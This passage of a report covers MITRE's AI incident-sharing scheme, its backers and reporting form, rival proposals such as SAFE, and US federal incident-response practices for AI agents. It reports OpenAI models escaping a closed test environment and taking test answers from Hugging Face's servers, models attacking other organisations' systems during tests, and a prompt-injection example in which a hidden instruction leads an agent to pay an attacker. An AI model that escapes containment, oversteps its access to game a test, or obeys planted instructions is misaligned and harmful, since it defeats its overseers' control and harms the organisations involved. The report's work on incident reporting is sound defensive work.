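In its report on 2025, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives a slightly higher count of 17 members, including all ten of its research partners, and calls Secure AI its largest project so far. The seventeenth member was probably Bank of America, the only research partner that Cunningham and Dotter did not thank.

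The number of backers hardly changed after 2024. The number of companies rose from fourteen to sixteen, but the newer list includes neither of the two non-profits from 2024.

A missing name doesn't mean that an organisation fell out with MITRE. A company may have funded another of the Center's projects instead. Cunningham and Dotter may also have thanked only the funders, in which case a non-profit could have helped without being named. The Center was still using the Cloud Security Alliance's work in January 2026, when it published a guide matching the Alliance's list of cloud security controls to ATT&CK.

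The changes affected the mix of expertise. The project lost HiddenLayer, the only partner whose whole business was protecting AI models, and Intel, its only major chipmaker. It gained two banks, bringing the total to five, so buyers of security products made up a larger share of the list. Seven of the sixteen partners have their headquarters outside the United States, compared with three in 2024, and Fortinet is the only American company among the newcomers.

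At least four of the six newcomers had already worked with the Center. Siemens was one of its founders, and staff of Ensign, Fortinet and National Australia Bank commented on other projects in its report on 2024. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, or any of the three organisations that the Center welcomed as new members in its report on 2025 (Abbott Laboratories, Marsh Risk and Aviation ISAC).

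Jon Baker, the Center's director at the launch, moved to AttackIQ, one of the partners, and Leslie Anderson succeeded him. Cunningham and Dotter wrote that some of the work would continue into "Secure AI 2026". They did not name the backers of that phase, so the May 2026 list may already be out of date.

### How many organisations report incidents or receive them

Neither a list of backers nor the other published membership figures show how many organisations use the initiative. Liaghati and Baker's December 2024 figure of more than 150 organisations was for ATLAS, which an organisation can use without ever reporting an incident.

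The Center's report on 2024 counted 46 organisations over five years, and its report on 2025 counted more than 50. The increase does not necessarily mean membership grew, because the later figure explicitly includes data contributors as well as members. Nor does the total show how many organisations contributed AI incidents, because the Center also collects data for other projects, such as one on insider threats.

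The Center for Threat-Informed Defense does not give the number of submitted incidents or data receivers in its report on 2025 or its blog posts of May 2025 and May 2026, though MITRE may have shared such figures privately with participants. In the report, the Center invited readers to join the sharing platform, and it still asks for data contributors on its project page, *Secure AI*.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published totals for a similar project, Sightings, without exposing any contributor. Organisations voluntarily share records of the ATT&CK techniques they have detected, and the Center removes identifying details and combines the records to find which techniques attackers use most. In the report on 2024, a Fortinet director said that two years of collection had produced 1.6 million sightings of 353 techniques in 198 countries.

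The AI initiative could never match those numbers. A sighting records one detected technique, and security software can produce them in bulk, whereas someone has to write up an AI incident. Even a few dozen good reports might be valuable, but a company deciding whether to submit one would want to know whether to expect a few in return or a few hundred. MITRE could tell it that without identifying anyone.

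### What the second phase promised and delivered

In May 2025 Sundar set four aims for the second phase:

1. to expand ATLAS with evidence from real attacks;
2. to "expedite AI incident sharing" by describing attacks and failures and distributing the information in anonymised form;
3. to produce reports of AI vulnerabilities that other people could verify and reproduce;
4. to write playbooks for testing AI systems with simulated attacks.

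A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The October 2024 update had brought eleven techniques and sub-techniques, five mitigations and four case studies. Much of the new material concerned AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

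They also reported progress on the fourth aim, having written scenarios in which a tester feeds hostile instructions to an organisation's chatbot, with code for swapping one model for another. They gave no results for the third aim and did not mention the AI Incident Sharing initiative by name.

The nearest equivalent to the second aim was the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. For these reports, the team investigates a major AI security event soon after it happens and gives defenders guidance while it is still useful. ATLAS also moved from two major updates a year to monthly releases, and the team made it easier for outsiders to propose new entries.

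These changes probably helped defenders more in the short term than a confidential database with few entries would have. However, they mainly sped up the public side of the work, which does not cover attacks that victims have kept quiet. Cunningham and Dotter did not say whether the first Rapid Response Report used any confidential submissions.

### The reporting form

The length of MITRE's form may have discouraged some reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting problems with AI, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. MITRE's form had the most fields, with 53, of which 15 were compulsory, while one of OpenAI's forms had seven in total.

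The length had some benefit, since only one of the other eleven systems covered more kinds of information. Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts and found that people who report problems wanted a simple form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* dates the launch of MITRE's site to "April", apparently April 2025, about seven months after the website went live. MITRE may have released a new version then. It was still looking for beta testers in December 2024, and the form seems to have grown since the launch, when MITRE required only a few fields. But the April date could also be a mistake, because Sundar credited the launch to the 2024 programme in his post of 9 May 2025 and did not mention a new version.

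Lack of awareness was another obstacle. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and that even fewer knew about bodies such as MITRE. This matters less for companies' security teams, which are more likely to know MITRE through ATT&CK, but an AI engineer may well be the first to notice a fault in a model.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, with six required fields. It shows further questions only when they are relevant, and a reporter can send the same report to several organisations at once. The team worked with MITRE and other organisations, so MITRE could eventually receive reports through the form from people who would not have visited its website.

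*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026) repeated the earlier criticism that MITRE's scheme asks for too little detail, including about supply chains. If an attacker has exploited a component that many companies use, a report that names the component lets someone warn the other companies.

Bieringer and colleagues have a competing format, which the European standards body ETSI has chosen as the basis for a reporting standard. Their criticism is still compatible with that of Longpre and colleagues, because MITRE could make the extra questions optional or show them only when they apply.

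Bieringer and colleagues also updated their table of incident collections to July 2026. It includes the public case studies in ATLAS but not MITRE's confidential database. The only collection built on anonymous reports had not grown in two years, and MITRE's scheme had not given outside researchers a new public source of first-hand reports in that time.

### Reports about AI agents

The form may also suit older kinds of AI better than agents. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) collected 23 experts' views on how to report attacks on agents. They wrote that MITRE's scheme and the format of Bieringer and colleagues cover "only AI systems", and that no security reporting standard for agents existed.

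MITRE could still accept a report about an agent, since an agent is an AI-enabled system, but describing what happened is difficult. An attack on an ordinary image classifier may involve one input and one wrong answer, while an attacker can interfere with an agent when it reads documents, stores notes in its memory, uses other software or passes work to other agents.

Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to record what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, how much autonomy it had and which tasks it delegated. For example, an agent might read a web page with a hidden instruction, save the instruction to its memory and follow it three weeks later, paying the attacker while handling an invoice. A report that covered only the payment would leave out the hidden instruction that caused it.

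Such detailed records may contain personal data or trade secrets, and some of the experts warned that attackers could target the reporting system itself. MITRE would face the same risks if it asked for full records of an agent's activity, because the detail that made its protected database more useful to defenders would also attract thieves.

Six of the people behind this criticism also worked on Bieringer and colleagues' format, so it is not fully independent of the earlier criticism. But the need for better reporting on agents became much more obvious in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests.

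### Calls for a dedicated sharing body

By then, AI security specialists were asking for something larger than MITRE's scheme. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among the field's priorities, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

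Gekker and colleagues argued that existing channels did not reliably collect reports of AI incidents, remove the sensitive details and share the reports with competing developers and the companies that use their models. They suggested a dedicated organisation, possibly modelled on industry bodies such as FS-ISAC, that would combine incident reporting with joint responses to attacks and regular exchanges with government.

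MITRE set out in 2024 to remove the sensitive details from incident reports and share the rest. Gekker and colleagues did not mention its initiative when they described the existing arrangements, and gave the Frontier Model Forum as their example of a partial solution. The omission suggests that the initiative had not become the obvious place for the whole field to share incidents. It is weak evidence about how well the scheme works for banks or hospitals, because they were mainly concerned with the developers of advanced models, of which only Microsoft had backed MITRE's project.

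### The SAFE proposal of August 2026

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, has proposed a system for reporting AI incidents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) links the group's formation to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed six days earlier. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

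The alliance published SAFE for comment on 4 August. Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) said there was "no broadly adopted community framework for confidentially sharing AI operational failures". MITRE's scheme was then almost two years old, and CrowdStrike had backed it from the start. The Linux Foundation was promoting an alternative, and "broadly adopted" leaves room for smaller schemes, but the statement is evidence that MITRE's had not spread widely.

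Both schemes promise confidentiality and take aviation as their model. They differ most in what they ask of participants. MITRE leaves each organisation to decide whether to report an incident. SAFE's members would be expected to report theirs to the exchange within four business days, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and to tell customers within 72 hours if there was a credible risk that their data had been exposed. Members would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security limits.

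SAFE would also publish more than MITRE, which sends anonymised reports to its data receivers. SAFE would notify the organisations affected and could publicly release tests, detection rules and recommended settings, which would help companies that belong to neither scheme.

SAFE puts more emphasis on near misses. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that "probes a boundary and fails". Reports of such behaviour could warn other companies that run similar agents, but the usual system for reporting software vulnerabilities does not capture it because there is no flaw to patch.

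Deadlines could solve one of MITRE's problems by assuring members that the others had also promised to report, but they could also deter companies from joining. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, were not members of the alliance in August, and neither was Google. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much support SAFE would get.

Some organisations take part in both efforts. Besides CrowdStrike, they include Microsoft, which contributed software to the alliance, and Intel, which joined it. CrowdStrike and Microsoft were also on MITRE's list in May 2026, so there is no sign that they left one scheme for the other. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reported that the Linux Foundation took the alliance over from Nvidia a little over a month after it began, to give it a neutral home.

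### The US government's practices of October 2026

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions. The document uses "super intelligence" for what most people call artificial intelligence. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test their models.

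The practices cover incident handling from preparation to recovery. The last three, on reporting, advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, also stressed that the practices are voluntary. They are guidance for developers on what to do when something goes wrong, whereas MITRE runs a service that collects reports and passes them on.

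The agencies also define an incident very differently. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions break the limits its operator has set. In a near miss, the agent comes close to doing this. If an attacker plants a hidden instruction and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it does not count as the main cause of a control incident.

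MITRE's scheme began with those attacks. If a bank's AI agent makes an unauthorised payment because a fraudster hid an instruction in an email, the bank could report the incident to MITRE, but the agencies would not class the payment itself as a control incident. If the agent makes the same payment without anyone telling it to, the payment fits the agencies' definition of a control incident, and the bank could also report it to MITRE as an accident.
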